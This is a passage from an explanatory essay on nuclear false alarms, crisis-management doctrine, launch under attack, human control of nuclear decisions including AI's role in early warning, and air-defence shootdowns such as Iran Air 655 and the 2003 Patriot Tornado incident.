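Yet SAC's alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile would have taken to arrive. The checking procedure caused part of the delay. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This automatically set off other precautions, including preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's emergency command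 aircraft had also taxied into position, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on, but the senior watch officer told its crew to hold.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the displays showed false missiles again. Engineers had added software to catch a repeat of the error, but it didn't work. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the duty officers held a missile display conference within two minutes, NORAD reported no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum by Odom, records that the alarm never reached a threat assessment conference. Because the officers recognised the failure, the alert lasted roughly half as long as the first.

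Sources disagree about which alarm led to a night call to Brzezinski. Robert Gates, a former member of the national security staff, later wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

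The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits that alarm. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the call better, and the numbers 250 and 2,200 resemble the 200 and 2,020 that appeared on the screens that night. Odom also wrote that he monitored the June conference. June seems more likely, but no document in the published set confirms either date.

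### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the satellites' data, had to judge the warning and report to his superiors. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that he took about five minutes to decide the warning was false.

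The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket motors. Petrov had no proof of that at the time. Soviet radars could not detect American missiles until they rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch, so a blank radar screen proved little in the first minutes. Petrov instead thought that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted a satellite system that had entered service only recently. The radars still detected nothing once any missiles would have risen above the horizon.

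The timing made the alarm more dangerous. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the National Security Archive describes 1983 as a dangerous year in superpower relations.

Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, although Gizmodo refers to his decision not to launch. A warning from his bunker would have gone to higher headquarters and the General Staff, and only then to the political leaders. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that one person could not have started or prevented a war, because a decision to use nuclear weapons required confirmation from several systems. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought the danger was real because the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate quickly.

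Petrov's report probably lowered the chance of a disaster. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors could still have waited for the radars, which would have shown nothing. But they would have spent those minutes with an officer endorsing the warning instead of doubting it, at a time when many of them thought an attack possible. His report was decisive only if everyone above him would have failed to wait for the radars, and there is no public record of what they would have done. Much of what is known about that night also comes from Petrov's own recollections years later.

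### The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never reached Russia's warning-radar crews. They saw a rocket climbing steeply off the Norwegian coast, which could have been a missile from an American submarine. Analysts have suggested the Russians feared that a single warhead would explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack.

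The radar crews alerted Moscow. Hoffman reported in the Washington Post in 1998 that President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase that connects Russia's leaders to the nuclear command system and spoke to his defence minister by telephone. Within minutes the radar data showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down in the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned.

How close this came to a launch decision is disputed. The alarm went higher than any of the American ones, since the president himself took part while the rocket was in the air. But the briefcase is for consulting and does not itself launch anything, and there is no public evidence that anyone proposed an attack. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used it for the first time, which suggests he didn't mind people knowing. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and there was only one rocket. The episode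 looks more like a consultation that ended early than a decision Yeltsin nearly got wrong. Russia has published nothing comparable to Brown's memoranda that could settle the question.

### What kept the alarms from escalating

The cases differ in how much help the officers had.

| Alarm | Other sensor evidence | Oddities in the warning | Relations between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Satellites and radars blank, noticed in about a minute | Some, but the scenario imitated an attack | Strained |
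| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Satellites and radars blank from the start | Random numbers that differed between posts | Worse, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 26 September 1983 | Radars blank, but uninformative at first | Only five missiles | Very bad |
| 25 January 1995 | Radar track led away from Russia | Only one rocket | Fairly good |

Separate sensors did most to end the American false alarms, giving officers a reason to reject even the realistic one of November 1979. The order in which sensors report also helped. In June 1978, a computer error in a radar system in the northern United States caused a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that an attack seemed very unlikely from the beginning because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. Other sensors should have reported the missiles first.

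Implausible data helped in June 1980 and in 1983, but it's riskier to rely on. Petrov dismissed five missiles because a real attack would involve more. In 1995, though, the Russians reportedly worried about a single missile because it might begin a larger attack. An enemy that knew which patterns its opponent ignored could also imitate them. The officers had recognised erroneous data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that arrived among the false data. Brown had the same worry and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real alarm.

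Wright credits low tension with some of the scepticism in November 1979. Low tension can't have been essential, because the officers rejected the June 1980 alarms just as quickly, after the invasion of Afghanistan had made relations worse. Tension probably matters more when the other evidence is weak, since an attack is already more likely in a crisis. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official at the time and later defence secretary, asked what would have happened if the same computer faults had occurred during the Cuban missile crisis.

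Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, pointed out that a Soviet test launch could have coincided with one of them. The Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If each test occupied the sensors for ten minutes and tests came at random times, the chance that one would overlap with a 33-minute alarm was only about one in 200. The chance of at least one overlap would be higher over decades of alarms, and tests and false alarms might both be more common in a crisis, when forces are busier.

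The officers also had time to check because the first steps were reversible. SAC's crews could start their engines on weak evidence and switch them off again, while launching missiles would have required a decision by the president. This division is sensible because it let the bombers prepare to escape before anyone was certain of an attack. But it depends on the president also having time to wait, and the option of launch under attack reduces that time.

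One side's precautions can look to the other like preparations for war. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and objected that, according to reports, no senior official had been told. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as propaganda. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and saw "complacency" in how Americans handled such alarms. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

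### What the inquiries changed

The inquiries came too late to stop any of these alarms, but they could make the same fault less likely to return, though they did so slowly. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the request failed for lack of money. After that month's alarm, Brown assured Carter that it could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with and warning everyone concerned.

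Test data was mistaken for real data twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as real. The next day a switch in the wrong position at a ground station in Australia sent simulated data out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that no forces reacted. In the second case everyone had known about the test for 72 hours, so they saw the problem immediately, which prevented an alert.

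A separate test centre, away from NORAD's live computers, began work in September 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that staff could develop and test all software there. This keeps test data from reaching the live system the way it did in November 1979. But neither the centre nor the restrictions placed on testing after that November could have prevented the alarms of June 1980, because a faulty chip caused them.

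The faults of June led to their own repairs:

- NORAD stopped using the attack format for its line checks. The new messages reported only the state of the line and contained no missile counts.
- Engineers added error checks that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it.
- NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded if a message reported attacking missiles.
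- The main command posts kept a voice line open, so that officers could contradict a false display at once.

SAC also moved an independent check ahead of its bomber alert. The duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack. Under the new rule, the officer would usually compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors first. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), describes crews waiting until NORAD expressed confidence in its system or the direct sensor data showed an attack. The check used some of the few minutes in which bombers could escape a real attack.

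Odom doubted that the military should investigate itself, and in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission at once. Brown brought in outside computer experts, and Congress and its auditors also looked at the system. Five years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers.

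### Why the record may mislead

The only alarms available to study are ones that didn't end in nuclear war, since few historians would have survived to study one that did. Suppose that each of the four American threat assessment conferences, and each of the alarms of 1983 and 1995, had carried a 10% chance of a mistaken launch. There would still have been a 53% chance that all six passed harmlessly. Their harmless outcomes therefore can't show that the checks were nearly certain to work. Brown implied that they were when he told Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

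Selection also works in the other direction, since people remember the most frightening alarms and forget the many that officers dismissed in seconds. The list is incomplete. NORAD kept no record of false data from equipment faults before June 1980, although its staff thought such faults happened two or three times a year. The public didn't learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May until decades later, when Brown's memorandum came out.

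## How does crisis doctrine make time for confirmation?

The American duty officers of 1979 and 1980 could spend several minutes checking a warning because they had not started anything that was hard to stop. Political leaders need the same kind of time when two governments confront each other, to find out what the other side has done and whether it has understood them. Alexander George, an American political scientist, drew up an influential set of rules for doing this.

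### George's principles of crisis management

*Presidential Control of Force* (George, 1967), a RAND Corporation paper, begins with a failure in the Korean War. In October 1950 President Truman told General MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, to keep fighting if Chinese troops intervened, as long as MacArthur judged that he had a reasonable chance of success. Chinese troops fought several sharp engagements around the end of the month and then broke contact. Truman's three chief advisers worried that MacArthur had spread his forces too thinly, but each had reasons to let someone else tell the president, and nobody did. MacArthur advanced, the Chinese attacked in strength, and a long retreat followed.

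The Chinese may have broken contact to give Washington time to reconsider. George, Hall and Simons (1971) raise this possibility in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* but can't confirm it, because guerrillas also normally withdrew after a fight. Washington took the lull as a sign that China had limited aims or was having second thoughts. If the pause was deliberate, it failed because Washington didn't recognise it.

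From the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, George extracted seven requirements for using force in a crisis without losing control of it:

- The president authorises each military step and can monitor events closely enough to change the plan.
- Military operations include pauses, so that the opponent has time to assess what has happened, consider any proposals and reply.
- Each action demonstrates both resolve and the specific, limited aim.
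- Military moves fit with the diplomacy going on at the same time.
- The president can be confident that an action will work and will do little damage to anything else.
- The action doesn't leave the opponent with an urgent need to escalate.
- It doesn't look like the start of a large war.

The first two, presidential control and pauses, do the most to make time for checking. George wrote about pauses mainly as time for the opponent to think, but the side that pauses can use the same hours to look at new photographs or question a report. Presidential control matters because somebody has to be able to cancel the next step if new evidence contradicts the old.

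George and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements are hard to meet. A long crisis uses up the options that satisfy them, so a president has to divide each option into smaller steps and ration those steps. The requirements also frustrate military professionals, who would normally plan to strike quickly and with enough force.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of the sites two days later and kept the discovery secret until 22 October while a committee of advisers compared responses. Kennedy later said that if he and his advisers had been forced to act within the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently (George, *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*).

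The extra days gave planners time to examine the air strike, which had considerable support at first as a quick, "surgical" removal of the missiles. They reported that it would also have to hit airfields, air defences and warhead stores, and that some missiles might survive and be fired at American cities. Robert Kennedy later cited an estimate of 25,000 Cuban civilian deaths. The strike would probably also have killed Soviet personnel and put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to retaliate.

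George concluded that the air strike failed five of the seven requirements. A naval blockade did better because Kennedy could control it step by step, combine it with diplomacy, slow it down or speed it up, and begin it without firing a shot. It showed less clearly what he wanted, because stopping ships did nothing about missiles that had already arrived. The pause it created was also less valuable because Soviet crews could use the time to make those missiles operational.

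The crisis can't serve as a test of George's requirements, because he derived them from accounts of the same decisions they are supposed to explain. Korea is better evidence because the failure there came first, but it is a single case. George also warned that special circumstances had favoured success in Cuba. According to a paper from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the crisis is a better example of "the limits of presidential power" than of skilful management.

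### The submarine B-59

Events at sea on 27 October support that view. American ships were hunting Soviet submarines near the blockade line and dropping small practice charges to signal them to surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this procedure, and the State Department had sent a description of it to Moscow. Soviet commanders told the National Security Archive that the description never reached them, although Peace News, a British pacifist paper, states that the submarine B-59 did receive it. The Americans did not know that each of the four submarines sent to Cuba carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

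Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, gave the most famous account. The National Security Archive has published it in translation as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature had passed 45°C and officers were fainting. After about four hours of explosions, Captain Valentin Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. He then calmed down, consulted two officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

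Other crew members and commanders placed the worst moment later, after the submarine had surfaced at night. They said American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired cannon past it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo. Savitsky couldn't get down quickly because a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. According to the National Security Archive, the order never reached the torpedo officer, and none of the men who gave this version had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Both stories could be true, since Savitsky may have given the order twice.

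Many retellings include a rule that all three senior officers had to agree before B-59 could fire. Peace News presents the rule as fact and adds that Arkhipov refused his consent. Orlov described a consultation, but no rule or refusal. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, which would have left the judgement to each captain alone. On another submarine, the officer responsible for the weapon's security warned his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. These accounts imply at least three different rules. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff, so his rank may have influenced the decision whatever the rule was. In his only known public talk about the voyage, in 1997, he did not mention his own role.

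If Ketov was right, Arkhipov had evidence Savitsky lacked, and that mattered most. A second officer who had also gone below and heard only gunfire might well have agreed to fire. The delay caused by the blocked stairway also helped, but nobody had planned it.

### Reversible steps before irreversible ones

George's requirements are advice that leaders may ignore. Nuclear forces have also built delay and consent into their equipment and procedures, so that they can prepare on weak evidence but need much stronger evidence before they attack.

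Bombers allow the clearest separation between launching and deciding to attack. From the late 1950s, American bombers could take off on warning and fly towards the Soviet Union as far as a fixed point. Crews turned back there unless they received a coded order to continue. This is approval rather than a veto, so a crew with a broken radio would have gone home.

Even reversible steps can cause accidents as well as alarm the opponent. Two of the nuclear-armed bombers that the United States kept in the air crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered radioactive material. The United States ended its round-the-clock bomber alert in 1991, which made accidents less likely. But crews would now need time to load weapons before the bombers could take off, so a president might not have this reversible option in a surprise attack.

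Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so the safeguards on missiles all come before launch. Under the two-person rule, no one may handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone, and in an American launch centre two officers have to act together. Code locks, which the United States began fitting to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command. Such a lock on B-59's torpedo would have prevented the crew from using it while the submarine was out of contact with Moscow. The crew would also have been unable to use it if an American attack had destroyed the headquarters that held the code, and navies were slow to accept code locks for this reason.

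These safeguards protect well against a rogue officer or a panicking captain, but they don't test whether an attack is real. Missile crews check that an order is authentic. If a president believed a false alarm and ordered a launch, the codes would be valid and both officers would be right to confirm them.

### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles on warning of an incoming strike, before it lands. A country that does this takes an irreversible step before any nuclear explosion, the only evidence of an attack that nobody could doubt.

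An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, as Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini note in a 2026 study of AI and the pace of war. In a rough illustration, officers spend six minutes judging the warning, about as long as they took in November 1979. Reaching and briefing the president takes another four minutes, and sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos takes five. That leaves 15 of the 30 minutes for the decision. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 12 minutes, before these steps were finished. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

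Supporters of the option to launch under attack point out that the United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos at locations its enemies know. An enemy who was sure the missiles would stay there could hope to destroy most of them with about 800 warheads, two for each silo. If the missiles might launch before the warheads arrive, the warheads could hit empty silos, so the enemy has less to gain from attacking. The enemy only has to think a launch is possible, so a president can keep the option without intending to use it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, took roughly the position that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so.

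The main objection to the option of launching before the missiles land, which is partly right, is that it forces a decision before anyone can test the warning fully. Satellites and radars can check each other while the missiles are in flight, and in 1979 and 1980 they exposed the false alarms within minutes. But if the sensors disagreed, or the same fault affected both, the president would have no time to investigate. Waiting for the first explosions would show whether the attack was real. The United States could lose most of its silos by waiting, but it would still have its submarines at sea, which carry more warheads than the silos do and are very hard to find. It could therefore still retaliate, unless the attack also killed the people who could give the order or cut their links to the submarines.

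George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, noted that more accurate missiles, based closer to their targets, had made such "decapitation" strikes more plausible. He also doubted that leaders would be at their best in those minutes, because moderate stress can improve performance but severe stress narrows attention and makes thinking more rigid. People often recover from a poor first reaction if they have time. When Truman heard that China had intervened in Korea, he first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the problem. A president deciding about a launch under attack might have time only for the first reaction. George drew partly on laboratory studies of students, and he cautioned that their tasks were much simpler than a leader's.

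Some planners hope AI could give people more time to decide by processing sensor data faster. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that people would have to spend the minutes saved on checking the AI. A system with an excellent average record can still make a rare mistake, and its reasoning may be too opaque to examine quickly. They give no timings. Whether AI saves time would probably depend on how people check it. Comparing its verdict with a separate radar might take seconds, while working out the reason for the verdict could take longer than the missile's flight.

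### Perimeter and delegated retaliation

The Soviet Union worried that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". The system entered service in the mid-1980s. It used rockets that would fly over the country after an attack and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

How much of this was automatic is disputed. Some popular accounts describe a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, said that the leadership first had to switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and contact with the General Staff had to be lost. Even then, in his account, a small crew in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch the rockets. He and others said that designers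 had considered a fully automatic version but that the Soviet Union never adopted it.

Yarynich describes a human in the loop who could check very little. The crew would know that explosions had occurred and that Moscow was silent, and probably not much more. He still thought the system made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. That argument depends on the leaders believing in the system and on its sensors not mistaking an accident for an attack. It is also hard to reconcile with the secrecy around Perimeter, since a system that the enemy doesn't know about can't deter an attack.

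The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Its present design is not public. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview with two former US arms-control officials, discusses why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not.

### What governments have promised about human control

The United States made its broadest promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed it to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. Britain, France and the United States made a joint statement that year in almost the same words. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (War on the Rocks,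 *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024).

A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act for 2025, signed in December 2024, instead contains a statement of policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the authentication of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision.

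These promises cover different parts of the sequence. The Biden–Xi statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the act's policy mainly concerns what happens after that decision. Neither mentions early warning. Only the posture review and the joint statement with Britain and France cover it, through the word "informing". Even under that wording, an officer who passes on an AI system's output without seeing the sensor data arguably counts as a human in the loop. A later administration can also replace the posture review without asking Congress, because it is a statement of policy.

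Governments have added little since. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems. According to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC*, a report by the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, all the nuclear-armed states withheld support because of its vague wording. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In September, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described proposals for red lines around nuclear command systems. One of the experts, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, also wanted a shared definition of human control, because otherwise the United States and China could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Neither government had endorsed the proposals.

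Pravda.Ru also relayed a report that the United States, China and Russia were seeking a joint statement on human control at their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen. The summit's declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, found that it contained no arms-control commitments and set no date for the dialogue. Neither that article nor Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* mentions a clause on AI.

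The gap over early warning may not matter much yet. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, say nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning and intelligence analysis. They cite cybersecurity for nuclear command networks as one area of progress. The ChinaTalk discussion gives more cause for concern, describing AI as starting to creep into command and early-warning systems.

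War on the Rocks argued in 2024 that a promise about the final order does little to address errors that start earlier and pass through the system unnoticed. It proposed borrowing a method from nuclear power regulation: governments would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and assess the whole system against it, including the people. This limit would cover early warning, but compliance would be very hard to verify. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below one in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without an accident. Engineers would have to estimate it from the failure rates of the parts, and their estimate could miss failures nobody had planned for, such as the chip errors of June 1980.

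## Why have air-defence crews shot down civilian and friendly aircraft with people in control?

Air-defence crews have fired on false alarms several times, though nobody has fired a nuclear missile on one. Like people who assess nuclear warnings, these crews rely on radars, coded radio signals and computers that label what the sensors detect, but they may have only seconds to decide, and most of the aircraft around them are friendly or civilian. Official inquiries into some of these mistakes record who could have stopped the shot and why nobody did.

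### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that the crew's testimony differed so much from the system's data tapes that he asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why. His findings, with comments from two senior commanders, appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

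The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment across the control room. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that Captain William Rogers had followed the boats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired near his helicopter. His crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi missile attack had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before.

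Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away but could not identify aircraft types. The crew therefore used identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner replied throughout in Mode III, which all civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can use too. But about three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

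The sailor had selected the airliner as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The IFF equipment didn't automatically follow the selected aircraft, so it kept interrogating the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. The sailor announced a possible F-14. A petty officer who passed radar data to the commanders interrogated the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed.

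By the time Rogers fired, the crew's version of the flight had little in common with the tapes.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | Descending, with estimates mostly between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only | Mode II and Mode III |
| Course | Inside its airway | Turning out of the airway to attack |

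The crew's reports of range and altitude were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, the petty officer began reporting that it was descending. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps only because they had heard him say it. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously changed the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling all the time.

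Cox argues instead that Rogers asked about the airliner by its old track number and was given correct information about another aircraft. The computer had first given the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 and reused 4474 for an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared a number on the ships' data link, but somebody could still have used the old number. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported, so Cox could be right about at least part of the confusion.

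Anyone who looked at the airliner's entry on a console would have seen that it was climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a console in front of him but passed on the reports without checking it. He testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude, and they showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an aircraft three or four miles from the centre looked off course.

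Rogers had weakened another check before the battle by moving his best air-defence officer to the adviser's seat beside him and giving that officer's old post to someone with little experience. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, concluded that this removed a double check on reports from subordinates. The petty officer thought the replacement was weak and began to take the lead.

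Several other people had a chance to correct the error. An officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The crew looked for the flight in the airline timetable but didn't find it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. They also broadcast about ten warnings, by Cox's count seven on a military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. The pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to either frequency, and the crew took his silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile.

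Rogers asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to approve the shot. Less agreed on condition that Vincennes warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data of his own, so he relied on the ship's mistaken report that the aircraft was an F-14. Radar on another American ship, USS Sides, showed the aircraft climbing steadily, and the captain of Sides decided it was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the crew of Vincennes, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

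Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked in the remaining nine miles, and that without the F-14 label the crew would have kept treating it as "unidentified assumed hostile". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone, and Crist said the last report that the aircraft was diving may have been pivotal.

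Fogarty and Crist have the better argument. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's advice, because the aircraft was not emitting signals typical of a fighter. That suggests he was still open to evidence, and learning of a steady climb would have contradicted the most alarming report he had received. Crowe is right that a climb wouldn't have proved the aircraft harmless. The crew assumed it was hostile until somebody disproved it, and they had less than a minute left once it came within ten miles, so even good evidence might have arrived too late.

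All three officers found Rogers's decision reasonable given what he had been told. Crist censured the adviser for not checking the reports, but Crowe had the censure withdrawn. Crowe still recommended that the adviser or another senior officer confirm important reports that arrive just before firing, and that the screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Rogers decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he heard of the aircraft, and reading one number would have taken a few seconds of that time.

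### Patriot and the Tornado

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreporting correct data from the ship's combat system. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft because they trusted the system when it misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, explains that the system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, where objects are much easier to confuse. Early studies found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous aircraft badly, so the US Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to manage each step themselves.

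The Army came home convinced that the automatic mode worked, despite anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that by 2003 the culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, says the batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role. It says they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

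On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A British defence minister told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules (Caplin, 2004).

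The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) lists "wide classification criteria" among the causes of the shootdown. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the computer used a generic description of anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a jet descending to land could match it. A description based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower.

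The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's IFF signal. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working. The missing reply was weak evidence for the computer's label, even though it seemed to confirm it. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the encrypted military form of IFF, performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Even if it had failed on only one friendly flight in 100, about 410 of the 41,000 coalition sorties would not have answered. There were only nine ballistic-missile attacks, so a crew that treated silence as a sign of an attack would usually have been wrong.

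The Patriot crew could fire or wait. If the computer had classified the target correctly, waiting could have meant losing the radar and perhaps their lives. But the target was a Tornado, and the board of inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved it. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds, while the board estimated about a minute. They may have started counting at different moments.

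Even a minute might not have helped much, because the crew had little to check the label against. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was operating autonomously because of a problem with its communications equipment. The Defense Science Board found that such isolation was common. Different air-defence systems did not reliably share what they detected, it reported, and a battery could be "very much alone".

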